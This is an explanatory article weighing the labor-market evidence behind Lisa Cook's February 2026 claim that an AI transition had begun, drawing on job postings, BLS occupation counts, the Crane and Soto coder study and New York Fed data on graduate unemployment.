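# The labor-market evidence behind Lisa Cook's February 2026 claim that an AI transition had begun

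## What Cook said and what she cited

On 24 February 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook told a conference of business economists that evidence had emerged of an AI-driven transition in the US labor market. She added that it was too soon to see the effects in economy-wide figures. She pointed to lower demand for computer coders' work and a higher unemployment rate among recent college graduates, but gave no source for either observation. Economists have used several measures to track how both groups have fared, and they disagree about how much of what they find is due to AI.

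The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, works mainly by setting short-term interest rates. A 1977 statute gives it the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and the first two make up the "dual mandate" (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Reserve's Mandate*, 2026). The Fed takes stable prices to mean inflation of 2 percent a year, and maximum employment to mean the highest level of employment that the economy can sustain while prices stay stable. Under that definition, the cause of unemployment matters as well as its level, because lower interest rates can bring back jobs lost to weak spending but may do little for a worker whose tasks a machine now performs.

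Cook joined the Federal Reserve Board in May 2022, and her term runs to January 2038, according to her biography at the Financial Stability Board, *Lisa Cook*. Before that she was a professor at Michigan State University, and she had spent two decades working on the economics of innovation. The National Association for Business Economics (NABE) held its annual policy conference from 22 to 24 February 2026, with AI as one of its three themes. Cook spoke on the last day to open a panel on AI and productivity. Much of her speech, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook 2026), was about how AI might speed up the creation of ideas, which occupations might appear, and what the investment boom might do to interest rates. The labor-market evidence fills one paragraph of five sentences.

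### The evidence paragraph

Just before making this claim, Cook warned that "we appear to be approaching the most significant reorganization of work in generations." She said old jobs might disappear before new ones arrived, so unemployment could rise and labor-force participation could fall for a while. She calls this reorganization "the transition" in the next paragraph, which opens by saying that evidence has emerged that it has commenced, but that it is "too soon to see the effects in the aggregate." "Approaching" is slightly inconsistent with "commenced." She was claiming that the beginning of the transition was visible in some parts of the labor market, not that AI had already changed national unemployment.

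In her second sentence, Cook said that demand for labor in certain occupations has declined, "most notably for coders, a field ..." She named no other occupation and gave no figure, starting date or measure of demand. A fall in demand could mean fewer people at work, fewer vacancies, lower pay or slower growth, and one can happen without the others. AI's technical progress in coding makes it a plausible cause of the decline, but doesn't rule out other changes that affected employers of coders in the same years.

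In the third sentence, Cook said that graduates' unemployment rate had risen over the past few years "at a time when some employers are deploying AI" for tasks that entry-level workers used to do. Taken literally, this means only that the two trends coincided. Cook did not say that the employers using AI were the ones hiring fewer graduates, or that graduate unemployment would have been lower without AI. Yet she offered the sentence as evidence that the AI transition had started, and rising graduate unemployment is evidence of that only if AI caused at least some of the rise.

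Cook gave contrary evidence in her fourth sentence. Overall unemployment was "still at a low 4.3 percent", and recent measures of layoffs remained subdued. Low layoffs are evidence against a wave of dismissals, but they provide little evidence about hiring, because a firm that stops replacing the junior staff who leave will shrink its junior workforce without laying anyone off. Cook concluded from this mixed evidence, in her fifth sentence, that the exact course and intensity of the transition were not yet known.

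### Footnotes and press reports

The published text has eight footnotes. None of them supports the coder claim or the graduate claim, and the evidence paragraph has no footnote. The first is the standard disclaimer that Cook speaks for herself. The second and fifth cite her own speeches from October 2024 and July 2025. The third cites two news items, one on romance novelists who write with AI and one on a couple who let it mediate in their marriage. The fourth cites the Fed's inventory of its own uses of AI. The sixth and seventh cite Paul Romer's 1990 paper on ideas and growth and a 2024 study by David Autor and colleagues of how new occupations arise. The eighth, which is the nearest to the evidence paragraph, cites a speech she gave in Miami on 4 February 2026 as the source for her warning that displacement may come before job creation.

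Cook attached the fifth note to a remark about the extensive research on AI within the Federal Reserve System. The note refers to her speech *AI* (2025), in which she listed a good deal of that research. The studies cover the use of language models to forecast and to read documents, the speed at which people adopt generative AI, and ways to track layoffs from companies' notices. None measures demand for coders or unemployment among graduates. Cook discussed young workers in the Miami speech, but she did not mention AI in that passage.

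Short opening remarks for a panel seldom include full documentation, and Cook may well have had particular studies in mind. Readers who want to check her claims have to judge each one against published research on coders and graduates that she did not list, including a study from the Fed Board itself.

Press reports changed Cook's claim somewhat. In Reuters' *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise*, Howard Schneider wrote that she had pointed to changes in coding occupations and to "the difficulties some workers face finding entry-level jobs". The second phrase is broader than what she said about unemployment, which concerned the rate among recent college graduates. She named no data series, but the New York Fed publishes a well-known one that covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. That rate only partly captures how hard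 it is for newcomers of all kinds to get hired. It counts a 26-year-old who has just lost a third job as unemployed, but it leaves out a 19-year-old without a degree who cannot find a first job, and it counts a graduate who settles for bar work as employed. Cook did use the words "entry-level", but about the workers whose former tasks some employers now give to AI. The Reuters paraphrase seems to have merged the two halves of her sentence. The article also opened by saying that AI "has triggered a generational shift", whereas Cook had said that the country appeared to be approaching one.

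In *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*, a Bloomberg News report, Curran (2026) quoted the graduate sentence in full but left out the coders. Curran introduced the quotation by saying that recent data had reinforced the view that the labor market was stabilizing. Readers could therefore come away from one report thinking that there was a broad problem with entry-level jobs and from the other thinking that the labor market was stabilizing. Curran also reported that Cook said during the panel discussion that she expected AI might take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity statistics. Her forecast was about productivity, not employment, but it gives some idea of how long "too soon" might last.

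### Her earlier statements

Cook had discussed both groups before, and had left the causes more open. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for America's Workers?*, delivered at Ohio State University in September 2024, Cook (2024) used programmers as her main example of a job that AI could affect heavily, but left the direction of the effect undecided. She cited a randomized trial in which a coding assistant halved the time needed for a small project, and a second experiment in which programmers with an assistant submitted 20 percent more requests a week to add code. She argued that whether such gains destroy programming jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand for software, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

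If AI cuts both the programmer hours and the price per project by 10 percent, the effect on total hours depends on the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers order about 5 percent more projects, and total programmer hours fall by about 5 percent. With an elasticity of 2, orders rise by about 23 percent and total hours grow by 11 percent. With an elasticity of 1, total hours stay the same. In February 2026 Cook said that demand for coders had declined. That would fit an elasticity below 1, but it would equally fit a slump in software spending unrelated to AI.

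In the same 2024 speech, Cook noted that the unemployment rate among 16- to 24-year-olds had risen by more than a percentage point in a year, compared with almost half a point for the whole labor force. She added that some recent graduates were having unexpected difficulty finding suitable jobs, according to the Beige Book, the Fed's collection of reports from businesses and communities around the country. She attributed these problems to a cooling labor market, in which demand for workers no longer exceeded supply. She discussed AI later in the speech, as a separate subject.

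In July 2025, Cook still spoke of AI replacing jobs as a possibility. "As with many technological breakthroughs, a certain set of jobs may be replaced," she told the National Bureau of Economic Research's summer institute, adding that new tasks and occupations were also appearing. She did not say which jobs might be replaced or that any replacement had begun.

By the autumn she sounded more worried. After a speech in Washington on 3 November 2025, she told her host that she was still skeptical but also very attentive to AI's potential for "large and negative labor market consequences", as the Brookings Institution's *Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2025) records. Asked about risks to employment, she treated actual layoffs in the data as the evidence that counted. Companies had announced layoffs, and some employers had threatened to dismiss staff who did not learn AI tools, but announced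 layoffs may not happen, and the threats may only be a way to get people to use the tools. Three months later, she said that measures of layoffs were still subdued, and instead cited falling demand in an occupation and rising unemployment in an age group as evidence of the transition.

In a Miami speech twenty days before she addressed the NABE conference, *Economic outlook*, Cook (2026) said that youth and Black unemployment had both risen since the previous spring. Both "tend to be more cyclical than overall unemployment," she said, meaning that they rise faster than the national rate when the economy weakens and fall faster when it recovers. She had used almost the same words in November, in *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy* (2025). Both times she treated the rise as a sign of strain on vulnerable households, along with loan delinquencies and flat spending. She also said in Miami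 that AI might destroy jobs before it created them and that it was one reason consumers were gloomy, but she did not connect it with youth unemployment.

The two February speeches are consistent because one describes a rise in unemployment among youth since last spring, and the other a rise among recent college graduates over the last few years. But Cook's remarks in Miami also suggest an explanation other than AI for the rise she described in Washington. Overall unemployment had gone from 3.4 percent in early 2023 to 4.3 percent. If young people usually fare worse than average when the labor market cools like this, graduate unemployment should rise by more than 0.9 percentage points even without AI. Cook did not say in either speech how far the rise exceeded the usual pattern, which is the figure needed to judge whether AI contributed.

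### Concepts behind the evidence

Most of the unemployment figures in this debate come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The sample is about 60,000 eligible households, according to BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note*. The unemployment rate is the number of people without a job who are looking for one, divided by that number plus the number of people with jobs. The rate can fall when graduates give up looking, because they are no longer counted in either part of the fraction. A separate survey of employers provides the monthly count of payroll jobs.

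A sample of 60,000 households is large enough to estimate the national unemployment rate, but it includes rather few people from any small group. If it includes 2,000 people from a group and 5 percent of them are unemployed, the standard error under simple random sampling is about half a percentage point, so a one-month rise from 5.0 to 5.5 percent could easily be noise. Researchers who study coders or young graduates therefore average over many months or use payroll records that cover far more people.

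To study AI's effect on jobs, researchers usually sort occupations by AI exposure. In 2024, Cook described this as asking what share of a job's tasks AI can perform, how well it performs them compared with a typical worker, and how good the result has to be. For example, AI summarizes patient interviews well, and a small error in a summary may be tolerable, whereas a wrong diagnosis is not. The BLS now publishes official exposure ratings alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035, and in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* it calls AI's effects on employment highly uncertain. TechInformed reported that the ratings combine three theoretical estimates of what AI could do with two records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The top group contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives. A high rating means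 that AI can assist with or complete more of the job's tasks than in other occupations. It is not a forecast that the job will disappear, since a doctor whom AI frees from paperwork, for example, may see more patients.

Exposure scores become evidence about cause only through some comparison, and the commonest is difference-in-differences. The researcher takes the change in an exposed group and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group with little exposure:

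effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, cancels out. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. If something else affected only the exposed group, such as a collapse in technology investment, the formula would count that as an effect of AI too.

Slack is unused labor that stronger spending could put to work without pushing up inflation. Not all unemployment is slack, and that distinction was central to Cook's February speech. She argued that in a productivity boom, unemployment might rise without any increase in slack, which would leave the Fed's interest rates poorly suited to bring it down. She had made a related point about payrolls in November 2025. Job growth had slowed sharply over the summer, which would normally suggest more slack,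 but Cook attributed most of the slowdown to weaker population growth under the new immigration policy. When fewer new workers arrive, job growth can slow without adding to slack.

A slowdown in job growth is also easy to mistake for a fall in jobs. The payroll figures in the Miami speech show both. Total employment fell in October 2025, when the federal government shed many workers, and then grew by only 50,000 jobs a month in November and December. If an occupation's growth slows from 5 percent a year to 1 percent, after three years it will have 3 percent more workers than at the start, but 11 percent fewer than if it had kept growing at 5 percent. A difference-in-differences estimate for that occupation can be strongly negative even though nobody has lost a job. When Cook said that demand for coders had "declined", she could have meant that the number of coders had fallen or that it was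 no longer growing as fast as before.

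## Demand for coders

Whether demand for coders had declined by February 2026 depends on the measure. Employers were advertising far fewer software jobs than in 2022, though somewhat more than a year earlier. The number of computer programmers was falling, but the number of software developers, who outnumbered them fifteen to one, was still growing. In March, two economists on the Fed Board's staff reported that employment among coders, broadly defined, had kept growing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but at about 1 percent a year, down from almost 5 percent.

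### Job postings

Job postings respond quickly to changes in demand because an employer who wants fewer coders can stop advertising long before its workforce shrinks. A widely used index from the job site Indeed tracks seasonally adjusted US software development postings, with the level on 1 February 2020 set to 100. The index more than doubled in the boom of 2022, but by February 2025 it was about 35 percent below its starting level, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). Software development had the largest boom and bust of the fields the newsletter examined.

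On the day Cook spoke, the index stood at 70.89, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, on the St. Louis Fed's FRED data service. Employers were posting 29 percent fewer software jobs than before the pandemic. But the index had been about 66 in the first week of February 2025, so postings had risen by about 7 percent in a year. Postings for all jobs fell by 5.9 percent in the year to 23 January 2026, according to Indeed's research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Advertised pay for software development was 2.1 percent higher in December 2025 than a year before. As a statement about vacancies, Cook's "has declined" is right compared with 2020 or 2022, but wrong compared with the year before her speech.

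The recovery continued into the middle of 2026. The index reached 72.14 on 1 May, according to FRED. By June, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, software postings were up almost 15 percent since late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code. Postings for all jobs fell 7 percent over the same period. Coding tools improved a great deal in those months, and if they had simply been replacing coders, software postings should have done worse than the rest of the market.

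Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent, with some jobs counted in both groups. Software postings still remained 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall had returned to about their earlier level. Indeed Hiring Lab found a similar reversal in other fields. Between May 2022 and May 2026, the occupations most exposed to AI generally lost the largest share of their postings, but in the last year of that period they generally gained the most. Part of that gain may be an ordinary rebound, since the fields that had fallen furthest had the most to recover.

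In mid-August, Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* still found software much weaker than the overall market on Indeed's figures. By November the recovery may have lost momentum. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reported that "engineering demand has stalled". He used US hiring records and job openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide, whereas Indeed's figures cover US postings by employers of all kinds.

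### Programmers and software developers

The official count of jobs, as opposed to job postings, comes from a U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers. When Cook spoke, the newest figures were for May 2024, which BLS had published in April 2025 in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025). The table below takes them from BLS's *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* and adds BLS counts for May 2022, the last before ChatGPT's release. BLS published the May 2025 counts on 15 May 2026, in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

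| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 132,740 | 109,870 | 92,230 | −31% |
| Software developers | 1,534,790 | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +10% |
| Software testers | 196,420 | 199,800 | 186,740 | −5% |
| Web developers | 88,620 | 78,860 | 70,190 | −21% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 97,350 | 111,400 | 113,330 | +16% |
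| All five | 2,049,920 | 2,154,370 | 2,150,380 | +5% |

The trend in demand for coders depends on which occupations the word covers. The figures available when Cook spoke showed that the number of computer programmers had fallen by 17 percent in two years, while employers had added about 120,000 software developers, five times the number of programmers they had lost. In the May 2025 figures, the number of programmers fell by another 16 percent, the number of developers grew by only 2 percent, and the five occupations together lost about 4,000 jobs, or 0.2 percent.

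The two main job titles overlap more than the table suggests. Programmers turn designs into working code, and developers decide what a program should do and how its parts fit together, but the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* explains that their duties overlap in some businesses. The agency also expects some of the more skilled programming to move to developers. An employer who retitles a programmer as a developer, or replaces one with a developer, lowers the count of programmers without wanting any less code. The fall in the number of programmers is therefore poor evidence by itself that demand for coding has fallen.

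The agency's forecasts for the two titles differ in the same way. In August 2025, it projected that programmer jobs would decline by 6 percent between 2024 and 2034, partly because companies would use AI to automate repetitive programming. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated in August 2026, projects that developer jobs will grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. That is well below the 17.9 percent growth the agency had projected for developers between 2023 and 2033.

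The employer survey's May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of responses, the oldest from November 2022, so a sudden change in hiring would show up only gradually. The survey also leaves out the self-employed.

### How Crane and Soto counted coders

Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, avoided the problem with job titles by grouping occupations by how much programming they involve. The paper gives their own views, not the Board's. They chose coders because any effect of AI on employment should appear there first. In data that Anthropic released in February 2025, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of queries to its Claude chatbot but only 3.4 percent of the workforce.

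Crane and Soto began with O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes what people do in each of about 1,000 occupations. It rates the importance of computer programming to an occupation on a scale from 1 to 5. Where O*NET had no rating, they estimated one from the occupation's list of tasks or from related occupations. Software developers, one of the largest occupations in the group, had no rating, and the estimate was only 2.28 because O*NET's task list for them is mostly about planning and design. Crane and Soto replaced that estimate with a 4 after finding that many developers mentioned writing code when they described their duties in a Census Bureau survey.

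They then linked these ratings to the CPS, the monthly household survey. The CPS uses broader job codes than O*NET, so they averaged the ratings when several O*NET occupations fell under one CPS code. They counted anyone in an occupation rated above 2.76 as a coder. Ten CPS occupations qualify, including programmers, software developers, database administrators and network administrators, but also physicists and statistical assistants. In 2022 these occupations made up about 3.7 percent of US employment, or about 5.7 million people, more than three times the official number of programmers and developers combined.

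Crane and Soto had to use some judgment in setting the cut-off. Computer scientists and web developers, who share one CPS code and make up a third of all coders, have a rating of 2.78. Managers of computer systems, whom Crane and Soto wanted to leave out, have a rating of 2.75.

For each month, they took coders' share of employment in the CPS and multiplied it by the number of jobs in the payroll survey. They did this because total employment has grown more slowly in the CPS than in the payroll survey since the pandemic, which would have made many occupations appear to slow down when they had not. Their 133 months of data end in January 2026. They then fitted the equation

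ln(coders) = a + b₁ × post + b₂ × time + b₃ × (post × time) + error

where "post" is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. The coefficient b₂ is the growth rate of coder employment before ChatGPT, and b₃ is the change in that growth rate afterwards.

A change in growth could simply mean that coders work in industries that ran into trouble in 2022, when interest rates rose and pandemic spending on online services faded. About a third of coders work for firms that design computer systems for other companies, so a slump among those firms would slow coder employment even if AI had no effect. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had kept pace with their colleagues:

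expected growth = sum over industries of (industry's share of coders × growth of its other workers)

Suppose 60 percent of coders work in an industry whose other staff grows by 5 percent, and 40 percent in one whose other staff shrinks by 2 percent. Expected growth is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 percent. If the number of coders actually grows by 1 percent, the 1.2-point shortfall is specific to the occupation. This assumes that a slump shrinks all of an industry's occupations in proportion. A software firm short of money might instead cancel its new products and keep its accountants, and the calculation would then wrongly attribute the effect of the slump to a shock specific to coders.

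Crane and Soto tested the method on occupations whose history economists know well, using census data from 1980 to 2012. The best example is bank tellers, whose number stayed roughly flat as cash machines spread but would have grown dramatically if they had kept their share of the expanding banking workforce. The method correctly finds a large shock specific to tellers, and does the same for bookkeepers and telephone operators. For sewing-machine operators, it attributes most of the decline to the industry, which is also correct because foreign competition shrank the US textile industry as a whole.

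Crane and Soto picked these cases knowing how they had turned out, and they did not test the assumption formally. Their method can detect that an industry is using fewer people in one occupation, but it cannot identify the reason. Data-entry keyers, one of the cases, suffered a shock of their own from the 1990s on, and Crane and Soto suggest that either the internet or offshoring may have caused it. For coders, possible causes include AI, offshoring and a 2022 change in the tax treatment of software development.

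### Slower growth, not fewer coders

The table below gives their main estimates, in percent or percentage points a year. Coder-intensive industries are those where more than 10% of workers are coders.

| | Growth before ChatGPT | Growth after | Change | Change after allowing for industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9 | 1.0 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Coder-intensive industries | 6.1 | −0.1 | −6.2 | −3.6 |
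| Other industries | 3.9 | 1.9 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Coder employment had been growing much faster than total private employment, which grew by about 1.3 percent a year, but slowed to roughly the same pace. In the coder-intensive industries, it stopped growing. Across all industries, slower growth among coders' colleagues accounts for 0.7 points of the 3.9-point slowdown in coder employment growth, and the other 3.2 points are specific to coders. Coder employment was already growing about 1 point a year more slowly than employment among their colleagues before ChatGPT, and the gap widened to about 4 points afterwards.

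In this study, demand for coders fell only relative to what earlier growth and the growth of their industries would have predicted. Some press summaries missed this. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* reported that programmer employment was "still falling by about three percentage points a year". Employment was growing, and its growth rate had dropped by four-fifths, not by nearly half as the headline states.

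Crane and Soto estimate that about 500,000 more coder jobs might have existed if large language models had not come into wide use. They calculated this by applying a shortfall of 3 percent a year to 5.7 million coders for three years. They warn against calling the result the number of jobs that AI destroyed. Many people who would have become coders probably found other work, perhaps in management or in other jobs that now require some of the same skills, and AI may also have raised demand for labor elsewhere. The estimate equals only about 0.3 percent of payroll employment.

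The choice of trend matters too. Crane and Soto's chart extends the 2016 to 2019 trend in a straight line, and total coder employment is still fairly close to that line. Coder employment in the coder-intensive industries has flattened since late 2022. Someone who sees the hiring of 2021 and 2022 as a temporary surge could read the total as a return to normal.

Coders' pay shows little sign of weaker demand. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, though they note that a shift toward older, better-paid staff could hide one. In official figures, the median hourly wage of software developers rose 2.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, less than the 3.0 percent for all occupations.

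The gap between coders and their colleagues widened significantly only in the middle of 2024, well after ChatGPT appeared. Crane and Soto find this delay plausible, because few managers would have changed their hiring plans before they had seen the models improve. However, a formal test found breaks in the series at October 2017, March 2020 and June 2022, the last of which is five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test merged the end of the pandemic and the arrival of AI into a single break. They could well be right, given how noisy the sample is, but that noise also makes the timing weak evidence that AI was the cause.

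### How firm the estimate is

The slowdown appears in most of the checks that Crane and Soto ran, but its size varies. It remains when they exclude the worst of the pandemic, when they exclude 2022 and 2023, and when they exclude the computer systems design industry. They also ran the same analysis on the fifth of workers whose jobs are least exposed to AI, who should show no effect. These workers showed none in the full sample, but without 2022 and 2023 their employment growth dropped by about 1 percentage point a year, compared with 4.4 for coders.

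The definition of a coder matters more. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter smaller, the gap shrank from 3.2 points a year to 2.8. With a group a quarter larger, it was 1.9, and they could no longer rule out chance. Halving the group to the occupations where programming matters most gave a gap of only 1.2 points, with weak statistical evidence. Excluding software developers altogether raised it to 4.2 points. These last two results count against the view that AI coding tools caused the slowdown, since the effect ought to be largest where people program most. Crane and Soto reply that they carefully chose a group large enough to measure and narrow enough to show an effect, so they did not necessarily expect the results to hold under a different definition.

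The industry control is also uncertain. If expected growth is calculated from all workers in each industry, including coders, the gap falls to 2.2 points. This method tends to understate the effect, because a shock to coders also lowers the benchmark they are measured against.

The payroll survey, which has a far larger sample than the CPS, shows a sharper slowdown in coder-intensive industries. Crane and Soto report that payroll jobs in these industries grew by 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic and shrank by 1 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, a slowdown of almost 5 points. Their control, built from the CPS, implies a slowdown of less than 3 points among coders' colleagues in those industries. The difference is partly because the payroll figures include the coders themselves. But if the CPS understates the slowdown among their colleagues, then more of the slowdown in coder employment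 was industry-wide, and the gap specific to coders is smaller than 3 points.

Crane and Soto have stronger evidence for treating coders as highly exposed to AI. They compared two popular measures of exposure. One is based on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. The other, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, is based on asking GPT-4 which work activities a language model could help with. For each measure, Crane and Soto marked the most exposed occupations, which accounted for about a fifth of all workers.

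| Share of US private employment | High on Eloundou's measure | Low on Eloundou's measure |
|---|---|---|
| High on Anthropic's measure | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Low on Anthropic's measure | 9.9% | 71.2% |

Only about half of the workers in the top group on one measure are also in the top group on the other. The overlap is 10 percent of employment, compared with about 4 percent expected by chance, but the results of a study of "exposed" workers can still depend heavily on the measure it uses. Coders are the exception, with 99.5 percent in the top group on Eloundou's measure and 98.2 percent on Anthropic's. Crane and Soto chose to study coders partly because of Anthropic's data, so the result on Eloundou's measure is more informative.

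### Coding agents and software engineers

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. In June 2026, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argued in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that such agents had not replaced software engineers and would not do so even if the agents improved greatly. AI is most capable in software, where adoption has been fast and few regulations stand in the way. They reasoned that if capable AI led to mass layoffs, the layoffs would appear in this field.

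Narayanan and Kapoor divide an engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the product, which includes testing it and answering for it when it fails. AI has taken over much of the coding, but coding was never the bottleneck. They cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, depending on the study, and research on 100,000 developers at the code-hosting site GitHub, where AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but software releases by only 30 percent. They expect that as software becomes cheaper, customers will buy so much more of it that demand for engineers may even rise.

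They also examined news reports of layoffs. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and cited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to state in their mass-layoff notices whether automation played a part. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, and its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected.

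The official counts fit much of this argument. Employers had 10 percent more software developers in May 2025 than three years earlier, and the occupation that shrank fastest was programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs. The recovery in job postings also fits, at least until the autumn of 2026. But the decline in programmers is weak support because, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, it began long before AI could write code.

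Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on layoffs has less bearing on Cook's claim. They accept that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, since firms that dismiss experienced engineers lose knowledge they need to use AI well. The slowdown that Crane and Soto measured is therefore a better test of the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the estimate of 3 points a year, but they think coder employment is healthier than it implies, because the method "can't capture self-employment" and some of the missing coders may have started businesses.

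That objection seems mostly mistaken. The CPS counts the self-employed, so a developer who leaves a company to write software alone is still a coder in Crane and Soto's data. Developers would drop out only if, say, they started a business and described themselves as its chief executive. The BLS survey of employers excludes the self-employed, but Crane and Soto did not take their coder series from it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they note that Crane and Soto's coders are a much broader group than software engineers.

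The employment data do not yet support their prediction that cheaper software will increase demand for engineers. Employment of coders fell behind that of their colleagues faster after mid-2024 than before, as the tools were improving. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to respond strongly in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products, so the prediction may still come true. Some firms may also have stopped hiring because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21 percent had made large cuts in headcount in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent because of AI already in use. Crane and Soto cannot tell whether employers of coders were responding to gains they had seen or gains they expected. Firms could resume hiring if their expectations prove wrong.

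Most of these figures predate the much stronger coding agents of 2026. Crane and Soto's data end in January 2026, and the latest official count of programmers and developers ends in May 2025, three months after the launch of Claude Code. Only the job postings data extend well into the period of the new agents, and they measure how many coders employers are looking for, not how many they employ. Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim is that even instant, perfect code-writing would change little, because AI already does most of that part of the job. No employment series yet covers enough of 2026 to test this claim.

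## Unemployment among recent college graduates

Cook was right that unemployment among recent graduates had risen. The New York Fed put it at 3.6 percent in March 2019 and about 5.7 percent at the end of 2025. But recent graduates had begun to do worse than the average worker by early 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT was released. After Cook spoke, their unemployment rate fell, reaching 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The first study of the summer of 2026, when a new class entered the labor market, found no significant rise relative to comparable groups.

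### How the New York Fed builds the series

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes figures going back to 1990 on its web page *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, and usually updates them in February, May, August and November. It does not treat them as official estimates. The recent graduates they cover are aged 22 to 27 and include people with a master's degree and people who finished college five years ago.

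The New York Fed uses CPS data. According to Poleg in *Graduate unemployment*, it excludes everyone enrolled in school, seasonally adjusts the data and takes a three-month moving average. Its comparison group, "all workers", covers ages 16 to 65.

Two job-hunters in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) illustrate who is included in the unemployment rate for recent graduates. Irene Chang, who graduated in engineering in May 2026 and had sent out about 450 applications without getting an offer, is excluded because at 21 she is too young. The rate does include people like Jacqueline Kline, 25, who was also looking for work after finishing a master's in communications.

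Recent graduates make up only a few percent of the labor force, so the CPS probably reaches about 2,000 of them a month. If each month's sample were new, a three-month average of 5.7 percent would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The true margin is wider because households stay in the survey for four months in a row, so the three monthly samples include many of the same people. Chance could easily explain a move of 0.4 points from one quarter to the next, but not a rise of 2 points over seven years.

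Averaging also means the published rate takes longer to reflect a change. If unemployment jumped by 1.5 points in one month and stayed there, the published rate would rise by half a point in each of three months. Each new year of data changes the estimated seasonal pattern, which can slightly revise earlier seasonally adjusted rates. The estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 is less reliable than most because a federal shutdown prevented the October survey, leaving only two months of interviews.

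The New York Fed's second measure, underemployment, is the share of employed graduates in jobs that typically do not require a degree. The bank identifies these jobs using an education and training questionnaire from O*NET, the Labor Department database that Crane and Soto also used to define coders. The measure includes graduates working in bars, whom the unemployment rate misses, but it does not show that a job is bad. Poleg points out in *Recent Graduate Underemployment* that underemployed graduates need not be part-time, low-paid or in food service.

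### The path of the rate

The table below gives the main readings, in percent.

| Period | Recent graduates | Young workers without a degree | All workers | Underemployed recent graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2010 | about 7 | – | almost 10 | – |
| March 2019 | 3.6 | – | – | – |
| Early 2025 | almost 6 | – | 4.2 | 41 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 5.3 | – | – | – |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
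| First quarter 2026 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 41.5 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 5.2 | – | – | 42.5 |

The March 2019 figure comes from a New York Fed media advisory (2026), which compared it with a rate of 5.6 percent for March 2026. The early 2025 figures come from NewsNation's *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds*, which reported that the graduates' rate was the highest since 2021. The two comparison rates for the end of 2025 come from a chart in *The job market outlook for recent graduates* by Harrington (2026), an Idaho state economist who labels the group without degrees "young workers". Those for early 2026 come from *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* by Olson (2026), a data scientist. Harrington and Olson both put recent graduates' unemployment at 5.6 percent, 0.1 percentage points below the New York Fed's averages for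 those quarters. The latest quarter's data come from a local news report, *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

The size of the rise depends on the years compared. The rate rose by 2 points between March 2019, near the end of a long expansion, and March 2026. Averages over several years show a much smaller increase. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment* gives rates for graduates under 29 of 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 and 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, a rise of 0.6 points. Those figures cover a slightly different group and don't include 2026.

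The rate has also moved little since early 2025. It was almost 6 percent then, fell to 5.3, rose to 5.7 and fell again to 5.2. Most of the increase Cook described had therefore happened more than a year before her speech, when AI tools were far weaker. If AI had been pushing graduates out of work at a growing pace, the rate should have kept climbing through 2025 and 2026. AI could still have put some graduates out of work while an improving economy hid the effect. The national unemployment rate was 4.03 percent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026).

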